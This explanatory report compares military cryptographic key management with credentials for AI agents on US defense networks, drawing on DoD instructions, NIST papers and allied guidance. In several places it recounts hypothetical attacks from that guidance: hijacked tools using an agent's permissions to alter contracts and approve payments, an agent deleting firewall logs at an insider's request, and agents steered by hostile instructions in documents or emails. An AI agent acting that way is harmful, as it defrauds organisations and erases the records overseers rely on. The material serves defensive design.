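# Military cryptographic key management as a model for AI agent credentials

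## What are COMSEC keys and AI agent credentials, and why compare them?

Communications security, or COMSEC, is the military term for the measures, equipment and keys that keep a force's communications secret and authentic. Most of this protection comes from encryption, which depends on keys. These are secret values, on paper or in electronic form, that a cipher device needs to work. Over decades, armed forces have developed rules for handling them. A named person is responsible for a unit's keys, a central office keeps the master record, nobody may be alone with top secret keys, every key has an end date, and anyone who suspects a loss has to report it.

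AI agents are much newer. An agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and other systems. To use those systems, it needs credentials, meaning anything a person or program presents to prove identity or gain access. Keys and credentials are both short strings of data that can do great harm in the wrong hands, which raises the question of whether the rules for keys could also govern credentials, especially on classified networks.

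### What a key does

A cipher device uses a key to turn a message into scrambled text, and a device at the other end uses the matching key to recover the message. Cryptographers write encryption as C = E(K, P) and decryption as P = D(K, C), where P is the plain message, K is the key and C is the scrambled text. The U.S. Army's *Safeguarding the digital battlefield* compares a cipher key to a door key. The comparison works, except that a cipher key is only a number, so anyone who reads it has a copy.

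Military encryption relies on keeping the key secret rather than the machine. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) treats a class of cipher equipment as unclassified, though units must still keep track of it. Keys get far more protection because, according to the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020), encryption is only as effective as the control and accounting of keying material.

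Stations that hold a common key form what the Army calls a cryptonet, which may be a single link between two points or span several networks. The controlling authority, the command that decides who holds a given key and when to replace it, keeps each cryptonet as small as the mission allows. It does so because any station can lose the key, and one loss exposes the traffic of all the others.

A traffic encryption key encrypts messages, while a key encryption key encrypts other keys, so that a unit can store a traffic key on a disk or send it over a radio link in a form that is useless without the key encryption key. On the Navy's COMSEC workstations, a local key encryption key protects the database and expires after three months. The account manager, who is appointed in writing to answer for the unit's COMSEC material, must therefore start a "changeover" at least every 92 days, which re-encrypts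 the database under a new key. This layering is convenient, but it concentrates risk. A thief with one traffic key can read one net's messages for the period in which that key was in use, whereas a thief who has a key encryption key and the encrypted copies of the keys it protects can recover all of them.

In the examples so far, both ends share the same secret, which the U.S. services call traditional key. Their term for key that comes in pairs is modern key. The owner keeps the private half and can give the public half to anyone. Only the private half can decrypt what someone has encrypted with the public half, and anyone can use the public half to check a signature made with the private half. The U.S. Navy uses a modern key called FIREFLY to encrypt keying material sent between accounts, and a separate message signature key to sign the messages that the key management system sends.

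The type of key also determines who is in charge. A traditional key has a controlling authority, presumably because everyone on the net has to change keys at the same time. A modern key has no controlling authority, and a "command authority" decides who may order it.

### What a credential does

Passwords, certificates and tokens are all credentials, and they can be grouped in a similar way. A token is a digital pass, usually valid for a limited time, that a system accepts as proof of permission. Many are bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use, like a cloakroom ticket. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity from the US standards institute, warns that neither bearer tokens nor static API keys (fixed codes that one program uses to call another) prove who is using them.

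A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name. Its holder proves possession of the matching private key by signing a challenge with it, and so never has to send the key itself. NIST recommends protocols that give tokens a similar property. The two fields also share the word "credentials", which the Navy's manual uses for the data that FIREFLY key creates.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other allied cyber agencies, describes an agent as a language model connected to tools, outside data, memory and some means of planning. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, an agent can reply to emails, update software, or collect sources and draft a report. Some agents create other agents to handle parts of a task. Agents prove their identity to services and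 to one another with secret keys or tokens.

### The case for the comparison

The comparison that follows is an inference from COMSEC key manuals and recent guidance on AI agents, and no official document makes it.

COMSEC keys and AI agent credentials are both small secrets that a thief can copy. Unlike stealing a rifle, photographing a key list or copying a token leaves the original in place and still working. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, a 2026 paper on keeping agents' signing keys inside secure hardware, notes that the usual ways of storing agents' credentials all place the raw key, at some stage, in memory that the host computer can reach. NIST adds that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

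The Navy faced the same problem when its keys became electronic. Its system gives a proper accounting number only to electronic keys designated "copy none, move once", while other electronic keys can carry the number zero. This is probably because a serial number identifies something only while exactly one copy exists, and the same reasoning would apply to an agent's token.

Whoever holds the secret can use it. A cipher device works for anyone who loads the right key, and a service that accepts bearer tokens will accept one from anyone who has it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors point out that a thief who works under a trusted agent's identity can invoke sensitive operations while bypassing the limits on the agent's behaviour. Any restraint the agent's makers trained into it has no effect, because the thief is not using the agent.

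Finally, both kinds of secret are widely distributed. The U.S. Army accounts for COMSEC material centrally but lets users hold keys at the lowest level that can physically protect them, so that they can react quickly when equipment fails or a key has to change. Agent credentials have spread with much less planning. NIST describes people giving agents their personal logins, after which the records no longer show whether the person or the agent acted. The allied agencies warn of organisations that share one token among several agents.

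### Where the two differ

An AI agent's credential lets its holder act directly, whereas a stolen COMSEC key mostly lets the thief read or forge messages. Stealing a key can lose a battle, but the harm usually depends on an enemy acting on what he has read or a soldier believing a false order.

The allied agencies illustrate this with an invented case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted identity.

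Credentials can also be misused without being stolen. In another of the agencies' examples, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to. Secure hardware would not prevent this. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* concedes that an agent manipulated by an attacker can still abuse a key it is authorised to use. Unlike a key, the program that holds a credential has behaviour of its own, so it is debatable whether an agent is more like the cleared person who looks after a key or the machine that person loads it into.

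Keys and credentials also differ in when a compromise does damage. An enemy who recorded radio traffic last year may be able to decrypt it with a traditional key stolen today, and issuing a new key protects only later traffic. Revoking a credential can end its power immediately, but it does not restore a deleted file or reverse a payment. What a credential permits therefore matters at least as much as who holds it, and custody rules govern only who holds it.

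### How far agents have reached military networks

The large numbers all come from unclassified work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, opened in December 2025. By mid-April 2026, military and civilian staff had built over 103,000 agents on it in less than five weeks, using a Google tool that requires no programming, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. The platform had recorded more than 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person's use of one agent. That is about eleven sessions per agent, and since the popular agents account for thousands each, many of the rest probably saw very little use. The agents are authorised only for unclassified tasks, at a security tier named Impact Level 5. Typical jobs include drafting after-action reports, which a human is supposed to review.

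Later figures count people rather than agents. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* gave the total for June. In September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quoted a senior official who put the total at 1.7 million, including about 500,000 more or less daily users. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared a day later. The 1.7 million figure was probably out of date, since the total number of people who have ever used the platform can't be lower than the number who used it in one week. For agents, Harper still repeated the spring figure of 100,000, and there seems to be no newer public count. That figure doesn't show how many credentials are in use, because some agents may need only the login of the person who runs them.

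Public evidence of AI models on classified networks is clearer than evidence of AI agents there. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, and Level 7 handles more tightly restricted data. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. It was not clear when the models would arrive or how the department would use them.

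Anthropic had deployed its models on classified systems earlier, but a dispute over military use led the defense secretary to label the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department was close to finishing the move to other suppliers. The same month, the official Harper quoted said the wider rollout was still to come. Frontier models would reach the secret network first, then the top secret network, and then special access programs, which have even tighter limits.

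An Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends networks, made up of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published a week later, describes documents on ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage program for agents that would find their way through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets there. Both articles describe plans, and neither gives the number of agents at work on a classified network, but the plans suggest what a credential might one day permit. The allied agencies' advice of the same year, which the NSA co-signed, was to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

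### Proposals so far, and the public rules

A search found no official or scholarly proposal to apply COMSEC rules to AI agents. The closest match is Garris's *The Stolen Credentials Battlefield*, a column for technology executives. Garris urges businesses to copy the military practice of giving each key a cryptoperiod, the time for which it is authorised for use, and to give every credential an owner, a place in a central inventory and a tested way of revoking it. The column discusses ordinary business credentials and does not cover agents.

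Officials have approached the problem through identity. In August 2026 Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system covering people, devices and agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) compares what is needed to a digital birth certificate. Cossa said agencies did not yet share a unified system, and he planned pilots for the autumn.

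The engineering paper *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a design that resembles key custody, though it doesn't start from that practice. The design builds on passkeys, which people use to log in without passwords, and keeps an agent's keys in hardware that will not export them. A named human approves every credential and every high-risk action, and a cloud agent's key lasts for a single task.

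The NSA would be the obvious body to connect the two fields, since it sets national COMSEC policy and helped write the guidance on agents. But according to that guidance, controls designed for human actors "do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents. COMSEC has many such controls, which rely on people who sign receipts and can go to prison.

Most of the detailed public rules on keys are American, and the fullest are in the Navy manual of June 2017. It binds the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Coast Guard and the Military Sealift Command, and it warns that breaches could bring prosecution under the espionage laws. Because the Navy derived it partly from NSA and national policy, much of it should resemble what the other services do. The Army's 2020 publication is easier to read, but it describes methods without prescribing them, and Army regulations override it where they conflict.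 The Navy manual leaves certain sealed authentication material, which always requires two people, to a separate instruction from the Joint Chiefs. It also describes the Electronic Key Management System, while the Army's text includes that system's successor, the Key Management Infrastructure. Some of the Navy manual's procedures will therefore have changed, even where the principles have not.

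## How does an AI agent get a credential on a US military network today?

An AI agent on a US military network can use the login of the person running it, a shared account meant for software, a fixed API key, its own certificate, or a short-lived token for a single job. Defense Department (DoD) rules issued in 2023 already allow certificates for AI programs on both secret-level and unclassified networks, though the department probably wrote them with simpler software in mind. Public documents don't show how many agents use each kind of credential.

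| Means of access | Who issues it | What it proves | How long it lasts | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The department issues it to a person, who lets the agent use it | That the caller has that person's access | As long as the person's session or account | The person's name, even if the agent acted |
| Shared service account | The administrator of the system | That the caller has the account's password or key | Until someone changes the secret or closes the account | The account's name, but not which program used it |
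| Static API key | The owner of the service that the key opens | Only that the caller has the key | Until someone revokes it, unless the owner set an end date | The key's label, if the service records one |
| Own certificate | A certification authority, after a sponsor vouches for the agent | That the caller holds the private key of a named agent | Until the date in the certificate, or until revocation | The agent's name, but not always the person it served |
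| Short-lived token | An identity provider or similar server | That the server approved this access | Usually minutes or hours | Both the agent and the person, if the token names them and the service records it |

### Borrowed logins, shared accounts and fixed keys

People mostly log in to Defense Department networks with a smart card. They use the common access card on unclassified networks and a separate hardware credential on SIPRNET, the secret-level network. A card can't be pasted into a chat window like a password, but an agent running on an officer's computer doesn't need the card. Once the officer has logged in, a program running under that account can generally do whatever the officer can. NIST warns that such an agent impersonates the user, inherits the user's full access, and may do things the user never understood or agreed to. Logins can also leak through an agent. *Accenture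 contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which Pentagon logins apparently leaked this way.

DoD Instruction 8520.03, *Identity Authentication for Information Systems* (2023), says that a "non-person entity" may act on a person's behalf but "must be independently authorized to perform any actions". The government uses this term for a device, service or program that has its own digital identity, but the definition excludes anything that doesn't authenticate itself to people or to other systems. An agent working inside an officer's open session might never authenticate itself. On a literal reading, the rule then wouldn't bar it from using the officer's login, even though such agents' actions are the hardest to tell apart from a person's.

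Administrators create service accounts for programs that run unattended, such as a nightly backup, and several agents can easily end up sharing one. DoD is much stricter when people share a role. Its Instruction 8520.02, *Public Key Infrastructure and Public Key Enabling* (2023), allows watch officers to hand over one hardware token at the end of a shift, but they must sign it in and out, and only one person may have it at a time. A service account has no such handover, so ten agents can use it at once, and the log will record all their actions under one name.

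The authentication instruction requires whoever issues a credential to give it an identifier that no other entity shares. That prevents the problem only if someone has registered each agent as a separate entity. If an administrator account can't use certificates or stronger login methods, its owner must change the password at least weekly, or within an hour of each use if the change is fully automatic. The same rule would apply to an agent with administrator powers, because the instruction holds programs that log in as users to the standards it sets for people.

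A static API key is often the quickest way to connect an agent to a service. NIST objects that such a key doesn't prove who is using it and usually gives access to everything the service offers. The department prefers certificates but allows exceptions. If a cloud service's management interface can't handle certificates, a tool may connect with a single secret, provided the vendor's security plan documents this and the department's cloud authorisation office approves. Programs may also use passwords or similar secrets on closed networks in guarded buildings, and on dedicated links that no other system can reach.

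Those exceptions make sense if the main threat is an outsider, who can't reach the network to try a stolen password. They make less sense for an agent, which is already on the network and may read a document containing hostile instructions. Some classified systems are isolated in this way, so the exceptions could allow the weakest credentials on networks with very sensitive data.

Federal officials know that these accounts and keys are multiplying. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Cyber Leaders Grapple With Growing Nonhuman Identity Risks*, Austin Clark, a security architect at the Transportation Department, said that a human account follows a person joining, moving and leaving, while the cycle for software is "register-renew-revoke." Clark wanted agencies to automate all three steps.

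### A certificate of the agent's own

A public key infrastructure, or PKI, is the collection of organisations, computers and rules that issues certificates and lets others check them. The department runs one PKI for its unclassified networks, another for its secret-level networks, called the National Security System PKI, and a third for networks it shares with coalition partners.

Instruction 8520.02 requires owners of servers, routers, phones and other networked devices to install non-person certificates on them. Under the same instruction, certificates "may also be issued" to robotic process automation (software that repeats office tasks), artificial intelligence and other programs acting for people or organisations. The wording is the same for unclassified and secret-level networks. An agent can therefore have a certificate, but this provision doesn't require anyone to give it one.

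An agent has no identity documents such as a passport, so a sponsor first vouches for its identity. The issuer then assigns a unique identifier and produces a certificate tying that identifier to a public key. It must deliver the matching private key to the agent without exposing it to anyone else, although it may send the key through the sponsor. Later, the issuer must disable any credential that goes unused for a set period, and revoke any that is compromised or whose holder loses authorisation.

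The sponsor is the nearest thing in this process to a COMSEC account manager, who is responsible for keys for as long as the unit holds them. But the sponsor's main job under the authentication instruction is to confirm what the agent is when it first gets a credential.

The department intends software certificates mainly for non-person entities. A software certificate keeps its private key in a program instead of a dedicated chip, so an intruder who controls the computer may be able to copy the key. Devices can protect the key better with a trusted platform module, a security chip built into many computers. The authentication instruction treats authenticators, such as private keys and passwords, as classified at the level of the resource they open. The wording is awkward, but it seems to mean that the private key an agent uses to reach secret data is itself secret. If so, an agent that copied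 this key into a log would be mishandling classified information. Military keys follow a similar principle.

The director of the NSA is the policy authority for the secret-level infrastructure, and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's shared computing, operates the authorities that issue certificates. The NSA therefore already sets policy for both COMSEC keys and the certificates that agents on secret networks would carry. The Committee on National Security Systems sets the detailed terms, chiefly in its Instruction 1300.

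Some parts of the department run their own local infrastructures, which other organisations don't trust. On secret-level networks, these may issue certificates only to a "system or device". It is debatable whether an agent qualifies, particularly if it exists for a few minutes and shares a server with a hundred other agents.

Both instructions list "artificial intelligence bots" as an example of non-person entities. The authentication instruction doesn't define the phrase, and it puts autonomous software in the same category as backup processes, network scanners and scripts. All of these must meet the requirements for human users, which become stricter as the data becomes more sensitive. This works well enough for key strength but less well for proof of identity. When a person reaches high-risk data through an identity provider (a service that checks identities and vouches for them to other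 systems), the provider must confirm that someone verified the person's identity to a set standard. NIST wrote that standard for people, and the instruction states that the standard doesn't address non-person entities, so an agent could not literally meet the requirement. Its owner could instead have it present a hardware certificate directly, or ask the department for an exception.

Neither instruction applies to special access programs or to systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, the intelligence material that the Director of National Intelligence controls. A newer instruction, DoD (2024), sets policy for managing what people and non-person entities may access once they have identified themselves.

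### An example: searching a logistics database

A certificate shows which agent is calling, but not why or for whom. Tokens can add that information. In this invented example, an officer on a secret network wants to know which units in a brigade are short of generator parts. The example combines the department's rules with open standards that NIST recommends, chiefly OAuth 2.0, which governs how servers issue tokens for limited access. A real system might differ in many details.

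1. At 09:00 a captain logs in with a smart card and types the question into an agent that already has its own certificate.
2. The agent connects to an identity provider and signs a challenge with its private key. The provider checks the signature and confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate.
3. The agent sends evidence of the captain's login and requests permission to read one table, the brigade's spare-parts records.
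4. The provider checks the captain's permissions and the agent's separately. The captain may change stock records, but the agent may only read them, so the provider approves reading only.
5. The provider signs a token. It names the captain, the agent, the logistics database, the permitted action and an expiry time of 09:10.
6. The agent presents the token to the database along with a fresh signature from its private key. The database checks both and returns the records, from which the agent writes a short answer.
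7. At 09:10 the token stops working. If the captain asks another question at 09:15, the agent has to obtain a new one.

The fresh signature in step 6 follows a standard that NIST's post calls Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. With this signature required, a thief who copied the token at 09:05 would also need the agent's private key to use it. If it were an ordinary bearer token, the thief could use it for five minutes without the key.

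The identity provider has a record of the request because the department requires providers to log every authentication attempt. The database can record that the agent read the parts table for the captain. If the agent had used the captain's login, the search would look like the captain's own work, and the agent could also have changed the stock figures.

This arrangement depends heavily on the identity provider's token-signing key. Anyone who stole it could produce a valid-looking token for any officer or agent, so it concentrates risk much as a key encryption key does. The department requires two people to configure it, and an independent auditor must check the provider at least once a year. A provider can't vouch for a login at a higher level of assurance than the protection of its signing key supports.

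Even a perfect token leaves some risks. The agent could copy the entire parts table in those ten minutes, although the question needed only a few rows. Its answer might also be more sensitive than any single record, because a list of shortages across a brigade is evidence of whether the brigade can fight. NIST's post mentions two specifications that would partly help. Rich Authorization Requests let a token describe permissions in finer detail. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, are meant to narrow an agent's authority each time it passes work to another agent. Neither specification provides a way to check whether a permitted search serves the captain's purpose.

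### The allied guidance of May 2026

The allied agencies' guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, gives the most detailed official advice on these questions. The NSA (2026) announced the guide on 30 April and encouraged defence-sector organisations to adopt its measures. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, issued its own notice the next day. Unlike the Defense Department's instructions, the guide is not binding.

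The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected parts, and difficulty in working out who or what was responsible. To address the identity problem, they recommend building each agent as a "distinct principal", with a cryptographic identity and its own keys or certificates. Agents and services should prove their identities to each other on every connection, and systems should refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry.

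The agencies want organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, though they don't suggest a specific lifetime. For actions with serious consequences, an agent should receive a credential only when it needs one and give fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged request.

One of their invented cases shows why a short expiry time isn't enough. A company uses an agent to handle customer support tickets and checks the agent's permissions only at startup. An attacker then takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent. Because the agent still relies on the old approval, the attacker can reach functions for managing accounts, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. A system that checked each request against current permissions might have stopped the attack.

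An agent should have as little access as possible and should not be able to change its own privileges. It may pass authority to another agent only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Designers should separate agents that read data from those that act on it. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a human should review any request to delete logs. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

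The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running unmodified code. This would detect an attacker who replaced the program, but probably not one who manipulated the agent through a malicious email, because reading the email wouldn't change the agent's code. A verified identity is therefore weaker evidence that an AI agent will behave as intended than it is for most software.

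The guidance supports its recommendations with threat descriptions and hypothetical cases, but no trials showing how much each measure helps. It makes many recommendations and ranks few of them, so a commander with limited time has to guess where to begin. Its advice on credentials, though, fits well with what military rules already permit. A unit could give each agent a certificate and use it to obtain short-lived tokens without waiting for a new kind of credential.

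### NIST's questions about agent identity

The guidance tells organisations to restrict an agent to the minimum access its task requires. This is hard when nobody knows in advance what the task will require. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise this difficulty in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstration systems with industry. An agent looking for generator parts might reasonably need maintenance records or shipping schedules, but a token that covers only the parts table would not let it read them.

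Much of the paper consists of questions. One is how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, which COMSEC manuals cover for military keys. Others are whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, and how a record could show which human authorised an action. For combined data, the questions are how to judge the sensitivity of what an agent has assembled and whether the user has the right to see it.

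Booth and colleagues propose building on existing standards. Besides OAuth, they list SPIFFE, a framework that gives each running program a cryptographic identity; SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts; and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools, which already uses OAuth for access. The project would begin with agents inside a single enterprise, where the owner has more control over the agents and the systems they use. A national military network is fairly similar to that setting, unlike a coalition network, where one country's agent might query another's database.

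An agent could start with very little access and ask a human whenever it needs more. But according to NIST's post, people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one. One alternative mentioned in the post is to approve the agent's plan in advance, which would reduce interruptions but require the human to understand the plan.

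The public had until 2 April 2026 to comment on the paper, which drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a summary of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. By November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and invited more on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of AI.) The page did not list the practice guide that the concept paper names as the project's final product. NIST's eventual answers will probably influence military networks even if they don't bind them, because the Defense Department already uses NIST's definitions of how strong a login must be.

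### The intelligence community's "digital birth certificate"

On the intelligence networks that the two Defense Department instructions leave out, information often has to move between agencies. If one agency's agent requests another agency's data, the second agency needs a reliable way to identify the agent and determine what it may see. The government had no unified way of doing this when Douglas Cossa of the intelligence community called for a common identity system in August 2026.

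The comparison with a birth certificate suggests that an agent has a lasting identity to which each agency can attach its own permissions. It is less clear what should count as an agent's birth. An organisation can copy an agent, give it new instructions or replace its underlying model, and the agent might then behave quite differently under the same name. Someone will have to decide which of those changes require a new certificate.

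Cossa also described a conflict between agents and zero trust, a security approach that checks every request, even those from inside the network. Agencies had spent years reducing access to the minimum, and were now giving an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently". Cossa proposed combining a common identity system with detailed rules about which data each person, device or agent may reach.

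Cossa's office has invested in a shared identity service and planned to use the autumn pilots to test tools in operational settings. Breaking Defense's report on the speech doesn't give the number of agents in the pilots or the criteria for success. A useful pilot would test whether one agency can recognise another's agent, limit what it reads and quickly cut off its access.

The Defense Department is also still building its common system for managing identities, credentials and access across the department. In November 2026 DISA was looking for a company to develop a prototype, according to *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026). The authentication instruction requires system owners to use department-wide identity services where these meet their needs, so agents' credentials may eventually have to come through whatever DISA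 builds.

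## How is a military key made and delivered?

A command first decides that certain stations need to communicate securely. The NSA or an authorised account then generates the key and sends it in encrypted form to the unit that needs it, where someone loads it into a radio from a handheld device. Several people take part in this process, but if the key is electronic, none of them normally needs to see it. An AI agent could similarly use a credential without seeing it, which would make the credential hard to steal but do little to prevent misuse.

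### Planning and ordering

Suppose an Army division needs a new radio net for an exercise. Its signal staff use the operation order to work out which units will take part, what communications they need, and for how long. Every station must have compatible equipment and the same key. According to the U.S. Army, the planner draws up the net and the account manager supplies a "short title", or name, for each key the net uses. Planners can then discuss and assign a key without handling the key itself.

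The controlling authority decides how many keys to issue and when they take effect. A commander can delegate this job in writing to a technically qualified subordinate, but remains responsible for it.

The Navy manual *EKMS-1E* divides control over ordering keys among three roles. One may request a new short title, another may order key under an existing one, and a third grants these privileges. For modern key, which has public and private halves, the command authority appoints a "user representative" to place orders. The representative also tells the account manager what to expect, which presumably makes an unexpected delivery easier to notice.

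### Generation

NSA facilities at Fort Meade and Finksburg, both in Maryland, generate every type of key the US currently uses. Two more sites, in Arizona and Texas, generate electronic keys for the armed services. An account's workstation can also make traditional, shared keys, but modern keys come from the central facility.

Making a key locally is quicker, but it creates obligations. The responsible authority must state in writing that it wants local generation. A command that directs its account manager to make a key becomes the controlling authority for that key and must then support every station on the net. The U.S. Army's account is inconsistent about whether brigades routinely generate traffic keys. It says they normally do so only in emergencies, but it also lists generating these keys for its companies among a brigade's duties.

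The workstation is a personal computer attached to a classified device called an "advanced key processor". The computer handles orders and records, while the processor generates, encrypts and decrypts the keys. An operator needs a physical ignition key to unlock the processor, and removing its cover erases the secrets inside. Keys normally leave the processor only in encrypted form, known as black key. Operators may take out unencrypted, or red, key only for a mission-critical requirement.

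### Delivery to the radio

To send the new net's traffic key, K, to a distant unit, the account manager uses the workstation to encrypt it with a transfer key encryption key, T. This produces a wrapped copy, W = E(T, K). The unit's portable fill device, which carries keys and loads them into cipher equipment, already holds T. It decrypts W to recover the traffic key, K = D(T, W).

Staff at the account write W to a disk, convert the file, move it to a computer on the secret-level network, and email it to the unit. The unit signs a receipt, copies the file to its fill device, and connects the device to the radio. Headquarters Marine Corps' *Key Management Infrastructure* names two standard fill devices, the AN/PYQ-10 (also called the Simple Key Loader) and the KIK-11.

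An eavesdropper who intercepted an emailed key would get only W, which is useless without T. Copies of W remain in mailboxes and on workstations, so the U.S. Army wants units to have detailed procedures for destroying them. A unit can also make every leftover copy useless by erasing all copies of T.

Encryption reduces the number of secrets that someone has to deliver by a trusted route from many to one. That secret is T, which the account manager or another authorised person loads into the fill device before the wrapped keys arrive. A remote unit can avoid later trips by keeping two fill devices whose transfer keys expire on different dates, because the account can then send a replacement for one key over the air while the other still works.

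The table shows who may take each step and what they need from someone else.

| Step | Who may do it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a traditional key | Controlling authority | The commander's written delegation, if someone else does the job |
| Order a modern key | User representative | Appointment by the command authority |
| Generate a traditional key locally | Account manager | Written direction from the responsible authority |
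| Distribute the key | Account manager or alternate | The controlling authority's authorisation on file |
| Load the radio | User with a fill device | A key issued by the account |
| Archive the workstation's audit data | Client platform security officer | No other role in the key management system |

One person may hold more than one of these roles. For example, the account manager may also be the user representative and the workstation's administrator. The security officer's role is the most strictly separated, because the officer keeps the audit data and so should not be the person whose actions it records. Handling top secret key always requires a second person.

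### Benign fill and seed key

In the delivery described above, the key crosses the network encrypted, but the fill device decrypts it before passing it to the radio, so it is exposed on the last metre of cable. The U.S. Army warns operators not to attach USB devices to the loader while it transfers red (unencrypted) key through its fill port.

Benign fill removes this weak point. DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) Increment 2*, a 2017 review by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes it as wrapping a key under another key that only the wrapping device and the final device hold. The fill device carries the wrapped key W but can't decrypt it, so anyone who steals the device gets only encrypted data. The radio computes D(T, W) internally.

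Under Army accounting rules, a decrypted key normally needs full safeguarding and accounting as red key. But a key needs no additional accounting if it is decrypted inside a machine from which nobody can extract it, such as benign fill equipment. Controls on people can be lighter in this case because the hardware prevents them from copying the key.

Delivering a seed key instead of the operational key also limits exposure. The user loads the seed key into the device, mainly so that the device can contact the central facility and obtain its operational key. Anyone who intercepts the seed key before it is used may be able to impersonate the device, but the package doesn't contain the key that will protect real traffic. The U.S. Army prefers this delivery method because it considers it the most secure.

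### Changing keys over the air

Taking a fill device to every radio is slow and sometimes dangerous. With over-the-air rekeying, the station that controls a net sends the next traffic key over the net, encrypted under a key encryption key that the other radios already hold. Beforehand, it tells the other stations over a secure link when the new key will arrive and what to do with it. All stations switch to the new key at an agreed time. A separate manual covers stations that miss the change or join late.

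Over-the-air transfer also sends a key by radio or secure telephone, but the key is for use elsewhere, so the link carrying it keeps its existing key. The preferred method copies the key's dates with it. Otherwise the recipient has to type them in, and a mistake could presumably leave a station using the wrong key on changeover day.

Some equipment can also calculate a new key from the old one by a fixed procedure, K₂ = f(K₁). This avoids sending a secret, but an enemy who has K₁ and knows the procedure can also calculate K₂. Neither this method nor over-the-air rekeying can restore security if the enemy already has the secret that protects the key change.

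### FIREFLY

A shared transfer key works well between an account and its own users, but it is much less practical between accounts because every pair of accounts would need a different secret. DOT&E counted 549 accounts that had moved to the Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) by October 2016. Connecting all of them this way would take 549 × 548 / 2 = 150,426 keys. With public-key cryptography, each account needs only one public key and its matching private key.

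FIREFLY is the NSA's version of this approach. Its algorithm isn't public, but the published Diffie-Hellman key exchange shows how something similar can work. Both accounts use the same two public numbers, a large prime p and a base g. Account A chooses a secret number a and publishes gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. Account B does the same with a secret number b. A raises B's public number to the power a, B raises A's to the power b, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p. They can turn this shared number into a key that encrypts the keys they want to exchange. An eavesdropper who sees both accounts' public numbers can't feasibly calculate the shared number with an ordinary computer.

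The sender also needs to know whose public number it is using, because an impostor who substituted his own could unwrap the keys. The FIREFLY credentials that accounts use to set up these exchanges therefore need careful management. According to *EKMS-1E*, accounts find them in a directory, and the facility at Finksburg removes outdated ones. A Navy account that needs new FIREFLY material for its key processor must go through the Navy's central COMSEC office.

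A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman and most older public-key methods. In early December 2026, the NSA (2026) advised owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography immediately. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. If FIREFLY relies on older mathematics, which seems likely, a recorded key delivery is worth more to an adversary than a recorded message, because breaking it could expose all the traffic that the delivered keys protected.

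### From EKMS to KMI

The Electronic Key Management System, or EKMS, arranges all this in four tiers:

- **Tier 0** is the NSA, including a central facility that generates keys in large volumes.
- **Tier 1** consists mainly of two sites, at Lackland in Texas and Fort Huachuca in Arizona. They generate many of the traditional keys for large nets, and they keep the central records.
- **Tier 2** consists of the individual accounts, most of which have a computer attached to a key processor.
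- **Tier 3** consists of the users, who have fill devices and cipher equipment.

Tier 3 users never receive electronic key directly from Tier 0 or Tier 1. The key has to pass through an account first, so that someone close to the users knows which keys they hold.

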